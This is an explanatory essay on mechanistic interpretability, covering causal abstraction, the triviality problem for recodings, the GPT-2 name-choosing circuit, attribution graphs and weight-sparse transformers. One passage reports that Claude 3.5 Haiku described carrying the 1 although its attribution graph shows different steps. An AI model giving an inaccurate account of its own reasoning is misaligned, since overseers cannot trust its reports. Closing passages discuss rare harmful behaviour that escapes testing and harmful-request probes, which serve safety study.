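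Interchange intervention accuracy is one measure of approximate abstraction. To define such a measure, researchers must choose how to measure a mismatch, how often to test each intervention and how to summarise the results. *Causal Abstraction* gives the example of approximating ordinary addition with a model that can add only multiples of 10. If we round everything down to a multiple of 10, 17 + 25 becomes 10 + 20 = 30, while the true sum, 42, becomes 40. The approximation is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits, so the average error across all pairs is 4.5.

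The score depends on these choices. If a researcher never took activations from the pair (0, 1), the mistaken hypothesis about unit 1 would be right in 10 of the remaining 12 cases, or 83%.

An approximate abstraction may also explain a network better than an exact one. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the algorithm except that it treats one unequal pair as equal. An algorithm with that exception built in would match the network exactly. But the simpler algorithm lets us say that the network *misrepresents* the pair, which helps explain why it gives the wrong answer. The simpler algorithm may also predict the network's behaviour better if the network later learns to correct its mistakes.

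### Recoding the activations

In trained networks, groups of neurons rarely match the steps of an algorithm so neatly. In the earlier example, two neurons carry the mixtures (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. If x and y are both 1 and we replace the first neuron's activation with its value when both are −1, we change both x and y. To change only x, we have to rotate the activations by 45 degrees so that one coordinate is x and the other is y, replace x, and rotate back.

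Distributed alignment search automates this by using gradient descent to look for a rotation after which interchange interventions on the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts. When Geiger and others applied it to networks trained on the task with two pairs, they found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm directly, but found a match after a rotation.

Geiger and colleagues therefore allow researchers to recode the network's activations before grouping them, provided the recoding is reversible and so loses no information. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some suitable recoding of the system. Deciding which recodings are suitable is difficult.

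### The triviality problem

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (in 1988) and John Searle (in 1992) raised a similar problem, arguing that on a simple view of implementation, far too many things implement far too many computations. Suppose a program goes through the states P, Q and P, while a rock in the sun warms from 20 to 21 to 22 degrees. If we translate 20 as P, 21 as Q and 22 as P, the rock has gone through the program's states.

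A common reply is that implementing a program takes more than going through the right states once. David Chalmers proposed that each component of a computational state must have its own part in the physical system, and that these parts must affect one another as the computation requires. The rock fails this test because nothing about it determines what it would have done with a different input. Causal abstraction makes the requirement more exact, so it might solve the problem.

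Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it doesn't if any reversible recoding is allowed. Under the following conditions, every network implements every algorithm for its task:

- One can list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of all finite texts.
- Every layer responds differently to any two inputs, so no information about the input is lost.
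- In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough for its layers to match the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The theorem covers only interventions that use values the network or the algorithm could reach from actual inputs. The rough idea is that an interchange intervention mixes recoded activations from different inputs. If such a mixture never occurs in an ordinary run, a complicated enough recoding can map it to whatever activations make the network give the algorithm's answer.

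A small case shows how much work a recoding can do. Suppose a layer merely copies the four inputs, and later layers produce the right answer. We could recode the layer's activations as

(is x₁ = x₂?, is x₃ = x₄?, x₁, x₃)

This loses no information, since we can work out all four inputs from it. The first two entries behave exactly like B₁ and B₂ under interchange interventions, so the algorithm passes.

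But a rival algorithm passes too. It compares the first object with the third and the second with the fourth, then checks whether the results agree. With inputs of 0 and 1, this always gives the same answer as the original algorithm. To make it pass, we recode the layer as

(is x₁ = x₃?, is x₂ = x₄?, x₁, x₂)

The layer hasn't compared anything yet, so all the comparing is in the recoding.

The theorem doesn't apply to the network from the worked example, because that network discards information and so fails the second condition. The network's first layer is 0 everywhere for both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), but the first and third objects are equal only for (0, 0, 0, 0). No recoding can recover that comparison from the layer, so the rival algorithm fails. However, Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly meets the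 second condition, and they cite evidence that trained networks come close to meeting it.

### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

The theorem shows only that a suitable recoding exists. Sutter and colleagues also tested whether one can find such recodings in practice. They trained small networks on the two-pair task and compared the results with no recoding, with rotations, and with non-linear recodings learned by a separate reversible network. With rotations, the match to the algorithm above was good in the early layers but much worse in the third. With non-linear recodings, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer seemed to show where the network makes its comparisons.

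The most complex recodings even reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

They then turned to Pythia, a family of language models. After a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores one fact, whether the names come in the same order the second time, and uses it to choose the name. Only the two larger models in the experiment learned the task. With non-linear recodings, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size.

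The results for untrained networks go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. They suggest that the recoding itself had learned to do the task.

For one algorithm, accuracy stayed at around 50% with all three types of recoding. This algorithm stores a copy of the first object and works out everything else in a single step. Geiger and colleagues emphasise how hard it was to find the recodings that the theorem guarantees. Their emphasis is fair for this algorithm, although Sutter and colleagues suspect that their own recoding network was too small to find a match. For most of the other algorithms, finding a match was worryingly easy.

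### Many explanations of one small network

Even without complicated recodings, more than one algorithm may pass the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the researchers to check many explanations one by one. Their main example, like the tally network, computes whether exactly one of two inputs is on. It has two hidden layers of three units each.

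They searched in two directions. In one, they looked for circuits that do the task on their own, then labelled each neuron with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fits its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent labellings each. In the other, they began with an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its steps under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

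No network had just one labelled circuit, and larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700.

These totals probably exaggerate the problem, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network may store a value in one layer and pass it on to the next, in which case both locations are correct. The result that two different algorithms matched the same network is harder to dismiss.

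Spare capacity may partly explain why the number of explanations grew with network size. The tally network's units respond identically to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so nobody could find the steps of the difference network in them. A network with more units can keep more information than it needs, so more algorithms can match it. This would also fit their finding that the number of explanations fell as they trained a network on more tasks at once, up to four.

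### Restricting the recodings

One response to the triviality problem is to allow only simple recodings, such as rotations. This can rule out some bad explanations. Suppose the layer that copies its inputs sits in front of the network from the worked example. A rotation can still isolate the difference x₁ − x₂ without changing the sum x₁ + x₂, and interchange interventions on this difference always have the effect the original algorithm predicts.

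The obvious equivalent for the rival algorithm is x₁ − x₃. If we start from (0, 0, 0, 0) and set this difference to 1, the activations become (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0). Both pairs are now unequal, so the network outputs "yes". But the rival algorithm predicts "no", because only one of its two comparisons has changed.

Some evidence also suggests that networks encode information in ways that rotations can find. Geiger and colleagues list studies of language models that found linear codes for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks, and they know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of rotations rose with the model's performance, whereas the most complex recodings were accurate from the start.

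Networks don't have to encode information in a form that a rotation can separate. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences sometimes store a symbol's identity in the direction of their activity and its position in the size of that activity. If the same symbol appears twice, both copies lie along one line, and no rotation can separate them. A researcher who allows only rotations and finds no match therefore can't tell whether the network lacks the algorithm or encodes its steps non-linearly. The choice of recodings is a hypothesis about how the network stores information, and interchange interventions don't test it separately from the hypothesis about the algorithm. Neuroscientists face the same choice when they decide whether to compare a network with a brain using weighted sums.

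Rotations may also have supplied some of the answer in the experiments with Pythia, where they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. The restriction also doesn't give a unique explanation, since the multiple matches that Méloux and colleagues found required no recoding.

### Requiring the match to hold for new inputs

A recoding that has only memorised which activations go with which answers should fail on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues found that their recodings worked on new sentences with familiar names, but when they tested one on names it had not been trained on, its accuracy was low. Testing on new sentences that closely resemble the old ones therefore can't show whether a match is genuine.

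Geiger and colleagues make generalisation central to explanation but not to implementation. They accept that a system implements an algorithm under any reversible recoding, because the recoding in principle lets us control the system through the algorithm's variables. But they hold that some true claims of this kind explain little.

Their example is a system that works out whether the first pair is equal, separately works out the final answer from all four inputs at once, and outputs that answer. It never stores whether the second pair is equal, but a recoding can recover this from the two values it does store. To imitate setting B₁ to "unequal", we would have to rewire the step that produces the final answer so that it reports whether the second pair is unequal. The system implements the algorithm in the minimal sense, but few people would explain its success by saying that it compares the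 second pair.

On this view, an algorithm explains a system when it helps us predict what the system will do in unfamiliar cases. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we'd expect the child to solve it with arrows too. Huang and colleagues found that locating an algorithm's variables in a language model, using only linear recodings, helped predict whether the model would succeed on variants of a task, such as a task about prices with the currency changed from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

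This is the most convincing of the replies, because it gives researchers a reason to prefer one recoding to another and a way to test it. But it makes the quality of an explanation depend on which new inputs the researcher cares about. It also conflates whether an explanation is correct for some inputs with whether it generalises to others. A network may use an algorithm on a narrow range of inputs and do something else outside it, in which case a failure to generalise would not show that the explanation was wrong within that range. The requirement also may not be enough to single out one explanation of the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, because their task has only four basic inputs and an explanation in terms of logic gates makes no prediction for an input of 0.5.

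### Accepting several correct descriptions

Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation. If several explanations let us predict and control a network, perhaps we should use whichever is most convenient, as physicists do when they choose between two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions.

The layer that copies its inputs shows why this is coherent. "Setting the comparison of the first pair" and "setting the comparison of the first and third objects" are different interventions on the same activations. Each algorithm correctly predicts the result of its own intervention, so both give correct answers to what-if questions. They contradict each other only if we add that one of them is *the* algorithm the network uses.

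Giving up that claim is a bigger loss than it may seem, because Marr's algorithmic level is supposed to describe the steps a system actually takes. A list of algorithms that would each let us control the system doesn't identify those steps. The loss matters less for changing an output than for learning how the network works. Researchers who want a single explanation could add further criteria, but Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest circuit was not enough. They recommend tests that also justify what an explanation leaves out.

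Researchers can also compare networks without specifying an algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of two networks by altering components that don't affect the behaviour in question. If both networks work the same way, a variant's internal activity should be no closer to its original network's than to the other network's. They summarise the result as a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the two networks can't be told apart.

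They tried this on 600 transformers built to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sorted the list and others looked for duplicates. Networks that sorted in different ways had an average score of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with networks that looked for duplicates. They also tested two families of language model on the task of choosing the right name. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies of the models' circuits.

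If a small model and a large one work the same way, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one. But they would still have to find out what the small model does. The score could also miss a similarity between networks that encode the same steps in different, non-linear ways, because it measures how well a linear map can turn one network's activity into the other's.

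## Simplicity and faithfulness in mechanistic interpretability

Interchange interventions can test whether a proposed algorithm fits a network, but they don't determine how much of the network an explanation should mention. A researcher could describe every weight, a few dozen components, or only the steps of the algorithm. Neuroscientists leave out detail because of logic, human cognition, missing evidence and differing purposes. Some of these reasons apply to artificial networks much more than others.

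### What full access changes

The same logical reason applies here. The description "The network finds the name that appears only once and repeats it" could be true of many language models, but it fits far fewer once it specifies which components do each step.

The limit on what people can comprehend also remains. Kästner and Crook (2024) point out in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Someone who spent one second on each would need more than 5,500 years. Simon and colleagues compare a theory that covers everything in a network to a map as big as the world, which would have little use.

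Full access to an artificial neural network mostly removes the lack of evidence. Studying the network still takes computing power and researchers' time, and researchers can have full access without knowing what to look for, as the experiments on the computer chip showed.

As in neuroscience, people want explanations for different purposes. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, someone who only wants to steer a model roughly may accept a cruder explanation than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that one also has to choose how to measure precision.

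### Faithfulness instead of biological plausibility

When the network is itself the thing to be explained, the explanation has to agree with the network, and biological plausibility has no role. Researchers call this agreement faithfulness.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer, over a chosen set of inputs.

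Suppose someone explains the tally network by saying that it computes A − B and B − A, sets negative results to zero and adds the two results. This explanation is behaviourally faithful when the inputs are 0 or 1, because it always gives the right output. But it isn't explanatorily faithful, because when both inputs are 1, its two intermediate values are 0, whereas the network's tally is 2 and its overlap is 1.

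The definition doesn't specify which inputs to include or how to translate activations into steps of an algorithm. A complicated enough translation can make almost any algorithm fit. Even with both choices fixed, a small explanation may be less faithful than a large one, and researchers have measured the difference in several networks.

### A circuit for choosing a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early attempt. The team gave GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model scores each possible next word, and the team subtracted the wrong name's score from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name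 about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

A simple algorithm can do the task by finding all the names, discarding any that appear twice, and outputting the one that is left. To see whether the model does something similar, the team took a sentence and a second version with three unrelated names. They replaced one attention head's output on the original sentence with its output on the second version, but only along the direct route to the final scores. If the model's preference for the right name dropped sharply, that head contributed directly to the answer. They then worked backwards through the model, looking for heads that influenced the ones they had found.

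They found three main groups:

- Duplicate token heads notice that "John" has appeared before, and pass on where it first appeared.
- S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the next group away from "John" (the S stands for "subject").
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The copying is quite general. When the team simulated each name mover head attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

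The full circuit has 26 heads. To test it, the team replaced the output of everything outside it with an average from sentences with three unrelated names. These averages preserve the grammar of the sentence but not which name is repeated. The circuit alone produced 87% of the original difference in scores.

The circuit's size depends on what one counts. It includes 1.1% of the possible pairs of a head and a position in the sentence, but 18% of the model's 144 heads. The team also left the model's other main components, its multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), in place throughout. When they removed the MLPs from every layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The circuit therefore explains only what the attention heads contribute.

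### When a smaller circuit is just as faithful

Wang and colleagues found that a smaller circuit, with 13 of the full circuit's 26 heads, came closer to the whole model's average than the full circuit did. It differed by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so by this measure the other 13 heads do not improve the match.

Some of the missing heads become active only when others stop working. The team expected the model to do badly when they removed all the name mover heads at once, but the difference in scores fell by just 5% because eight "backup" heads took over the copying. The team guessed that this happens because GPT-2's training randomly switched parts off, which would favor a network with spares. Two other heads that the small circuit omits lower the right name's score. They may keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

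Because of the backups, the team added a test of completeness, which checks whether the circuit and the whole model still behave alike after losing the same heads. The small circuit clearly fails when it loses its name movers, because it has no backups and the model does. The full circuit passed when the team removed heads at random or one group at a time. But a computer search for the most damaging combinations found sets of heads whose removal made the full circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original effect, and the small circuit did about as badly.

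The 13 extra heads add little to an explanation of why the model outputs "Mary" in ordinary sentences, but they are needed to explain what happens after damage. The search for damaging combinations also shows that neither circuit is complete.

The algorithm is an even shorter explanation, and it yields a separate prediction that if both names appear twice, discarding duplicates will leave no name to output. The team tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" and comparing the effect with that of adding a sentence about John.

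| Test sentences | Average difference in scores | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject ("John") | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the right answer ("Mary") | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The prediction correctly identifies where the model has trouble, but not how much trouble it has. The model still gave the right name the higher probability more than three quarters of the time, which the algorithm can't explain. The team admitted that people could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attending to the second "Mary", which their analysis hadn't covered.

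Averages can hide failures on ordinary sentences too. Researchers still use the task, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong. In that study, the model answered 79.7% correctly. A circuit can reproduce the model's average preference for the right name without explaining why the model fails on the other prompts.

Sun and Toneva's comparison suggested that Pythia models of different sizes do this task in the same way. They add that the larger models needed more components in earlier work by Tigges and colleagues. The same algorithm can therefore describe a model with 160 million parameters and one with 2.8 billion, although the list of components has to change with each model.

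### Attribution graphs

Attention heads are large parts that may do several jobs, and even single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network packs more features into its activations than it has neurons. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, deals with this by building a "replacement model", in which a more interpretable component called a cross-layer transcoder replaces the original model's MLPs. Only a few of the transcoder's features are active at once, and researchers can try to label each by the texts that activate it. They then draw an attribution graph, which shows how these features affected one another and the output on one prompt.

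The replacement only approximates the original model. On its own, it chose the same next token as the original about half the time. To make a graph match the original model on a given prompt, researchers add error terms for what the features fail to reproduce. If an MLP's output were 10 and the features produced 8, the error term would be 2. *circuit-tracer*, a free tool on PyPI, draws these graphs with errors as separate nodes, alongside the features and input tokens.

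A graph with error terms gives exactly the right output on its prompt only because those terms are added to make up the difference, so the match is no evidence that the features explain the output. An error node can also carry something important, in which case the graph shows only that something unlabelled had an effect.

One well-known graph describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features estimate the rough size of the answer, while others work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, only 95 ends in 5. This isn't how children learn to add at school, and it can't be inferred from the addition function alone. When researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described carrying the 1. That method gives the right answer, but it doesn't match the steps in the graph.

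The graphs leave out a lot. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) object that the graphs don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. The connections between features are also noisy when averaged over many prompts, so researchers have to make a separate graph for each prompt, and each graph is detailed about one case but not very general. Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps.

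### Training a network to be simpler

Gao and colleagues simplify the network instead of the explanation. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

They tested the models on 20 small tasks, such as deciding whether a string in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used pruning to search for the smallest circuit that reached a set level of performance, with every other part of the model frozen at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing the few parts in a circuit also ruined performance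 on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

This lets the team measure the trade-off between simplicity and capability directly. If they make a model of a given size sparser, its circuits shrink but its predictions get worse. If they make the model larger but keep the number of non-zero weights the same, its circuits shrink and its predictions get better. The trade-off can therefore be improved, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and the team doesn't expect them ever to match the best models.

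The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and the team could describe it completely:

1. One neuron responds to either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text.
3. A positive value produces a double mark and a negative value a single one.

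A second circuit determines whether a list in the program needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. The obvious functional description, that the model counts how deeply the list is nested, is therefore inaccurate. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and an ordinary list with one averages 0.1, so the method works. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.1, and the model closes it with one bracket too few.

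The team predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long lists, and then found this failure in the whole model. They also made the model add an extra bracket by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. The failure on long lists also occurred in dense models of similar ability, which were not trained to be sparse.

Nobody could have predicted this from the description "it counts nesting depth". But now that the team has found the averaging, they can describe it without mentioning any components. The missing detail turned out to be functional, as with lateral inhibition in the crab's eye, although the researchers had to study the parts to discover it.

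These examples may be unusually tidy, because the team hand-picked circuits that looked simple. Each took about a day of a researcher's time, and a circuit for remembering a variable's type was only partly clear. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights. It reports that researchers can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights individually, which isn't true of the dense models it examined.

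A sparse network is easier to explain, but most people want to understand the dense networks they use. The sparse network then serves as a model of the dense one, much as artificial networks usually serve as models of brains in neuroscience. This again raises the question of plausibility, because a sparse model and a dense one could do the same task differently. Gao and colleagues tried to prevent this by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on ending lines of code with a colon had a weaker effect. These results are promising evidence about two signals, but they do not yet test whole circuits.

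### A global workspace in language models

Researchers can also look for large-scale organisation without tracing every part. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues claimed that language models have a global workspace, an architecture that some neuroscientists attribute to the brain. In global workspace theory, many specialised processes work separately and compete for a small shared space. Whatever enters this space becomes available to all the processes.

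The workspace claim is about functional organisation, so it could be true of both a brain and a transformer despite their different parts. But all of a transformer's layers read from and write to a common stream of activations, which makes some sharing almost inevitable. Showing that many components can use a piece of information therefore isn't enough to show a workspace. The shared contents should also be limited, so that one item tends to crowd out another, and changing one item in the workspace should affect many different tasks. Experimenters can use interchange interventions to test this far more directly in a language model than they can in a brain.

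### What should count as an explanation?

Kästner and Crook want explanations of how a trained network works as a whole. They complain that much research on explainable AI offers separate tools for separate situations. For example, one tool might show which parts of an image influenced a decision without showing how the network would treat a new kind of image. They recommend the strategies biologists use to find mechanisms, such as dividing a capacity into simpler ones, locating these in the system and putting them back together.

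They hope to find functional organisation, so they don't fully side with either functionalists or mechanists. They also don't think researchers need to go "all the way down" to the parameters. One of their examples is the work on curve detectors in InceptionV1. The researchers who did this work worried that the supposed detectors might respond only to certain curved objects, so they tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fillings. The detectors responded to all of them.

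Kästner and Crook accept that this research is slow, but expect findings about one model to carry over to others. They appeal to Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, according to which systems facing hard enough tasks tend to find similar solutions. The evidence from the task of choosing names is mixed. Models in the Pythia family use the same method, but GPT-2 uses a different one, perhaps because the task is too easy to lead them to the same method.

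Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard. For them, an explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

- It explains the network itself, not a larger system that contains it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network, and not just to convenient fictions.
- It gives a continuous causal chain from input to output, without unexplained gaps.
- Evidence could show that it is false.

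By this standard, saying what a component is *for* isn't enough. The third condition is hard to meet, since the circuit for choosing names leaves the MLPs unexplained and an attribution graph with large error terms has gaps by design. The quotation mark circuit comes closest to meeting it. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to compress what they explain, and any compression leaves something out. The two requirements are compatible only if a "gap" means a missing step at the chosen level of precision rather than any missing detail.

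They also state an assumption that the whole field needs, that humans can understand most of what matters in a network. A model might instead rely on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms. They give no argument against this possibility and leave the question to future work. Gao and colleagues also allow for it when they say that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

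Google DeepMind's interpretability team judges methods by whether they help with a practical problem. In 2025, it compared two ways of detecting harmful requests. One used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as combinations of a few features. The other was a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of activations trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe did better on unfamiliar kinds of request.

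Such comparisons are valuable because researchers can easily persuade themselves that a plausible explanation is a good one. But a tool can be useful without explaining anything, as a barometer is when it helps predict a storm. Similarly, a probe can detect harmful requests without showing what the model does with them, which may not matter to someone who only wants to block those requests.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that a large network can ever be explained just by adding up its small parts. They compare large networks to other complex systems, whose overall behaviour is hard to work out from their smallest parts, and prefer to start with high-level patterns in a network's activations. The dispute is partly about words, because Kästner and Crook count the study of high-level representations as mechanistic interpretability.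 The objection is strongest against attempts to explain large models weight by weight, and weaker against work such as the bracket circuit study, where close examination of one small model revealed a weakness that other models shared.

### Rare behaviour and safety

Safety is a reason to want both general and detailed explanations. Kästner and Crook discuss CLIP, a network that matches images with text. If someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP would classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't revealed this. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. The same weakness could be dangerous in a network that scans airport bags for weapons.

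A purely functional account, such as "CLIP recognises what is in the picture", holds for many image networks and for nearly every photograph people would test them on, but it fails on the labelled apple. Knowing about the neurons lets us correct the account to say that CLIP treats written words as evidence of what is present, which might be true of similar models too.

Very rare behaviour is harder to find. Suppose a model does something harmful on one prompt in a million. If researchers test an explanation on 10,000 random prompts, they have about a 1% chance of seeing the behaviour even once, so an explanation could match the model on every test and still leave the behaviour out.

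The usual way of finding circuits can even remove the part responsible for the harmful behaviour. Suppose this part has an activation of 1,000 on the harmful prompt and 0 on all others, with an average of 0.001. Freezing it at that average changes almost nothing on ordinary prompts, so a pruning procedure that uses this test will discard it as irrelevant. That is the right decision for the circuit's original purpose, because the part is irrelevant to ordinary behaviour.

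Recording more detail doesn't solve this by itself, because nobody can read the complete list of weights, even though it contains the cause of every rare behaviour. It helps to be able to inspect the parts that an explanation leaves out. The four main components of the quotation mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A person could check the other 32 for anything unexpected. The components involved in counting brackets have about 1,500 connections, and Gao and colleagues think that circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing the task.

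One proposal is to train sparse models to match larger ones only on important kinds of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. This would make training cheaper and might give useful evidence that a model is safe. But researchers would have to choose the examples in advance and might miss the rare prompt that matters.

Even a complete explanation of a network may not be enough to predict what a product built on it will do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that people usually interact with systems in which a model uses tools, generates many answers or works with other models. A group of models, like a flock of birds, can behave in ways that studying each member separately would not reveal.
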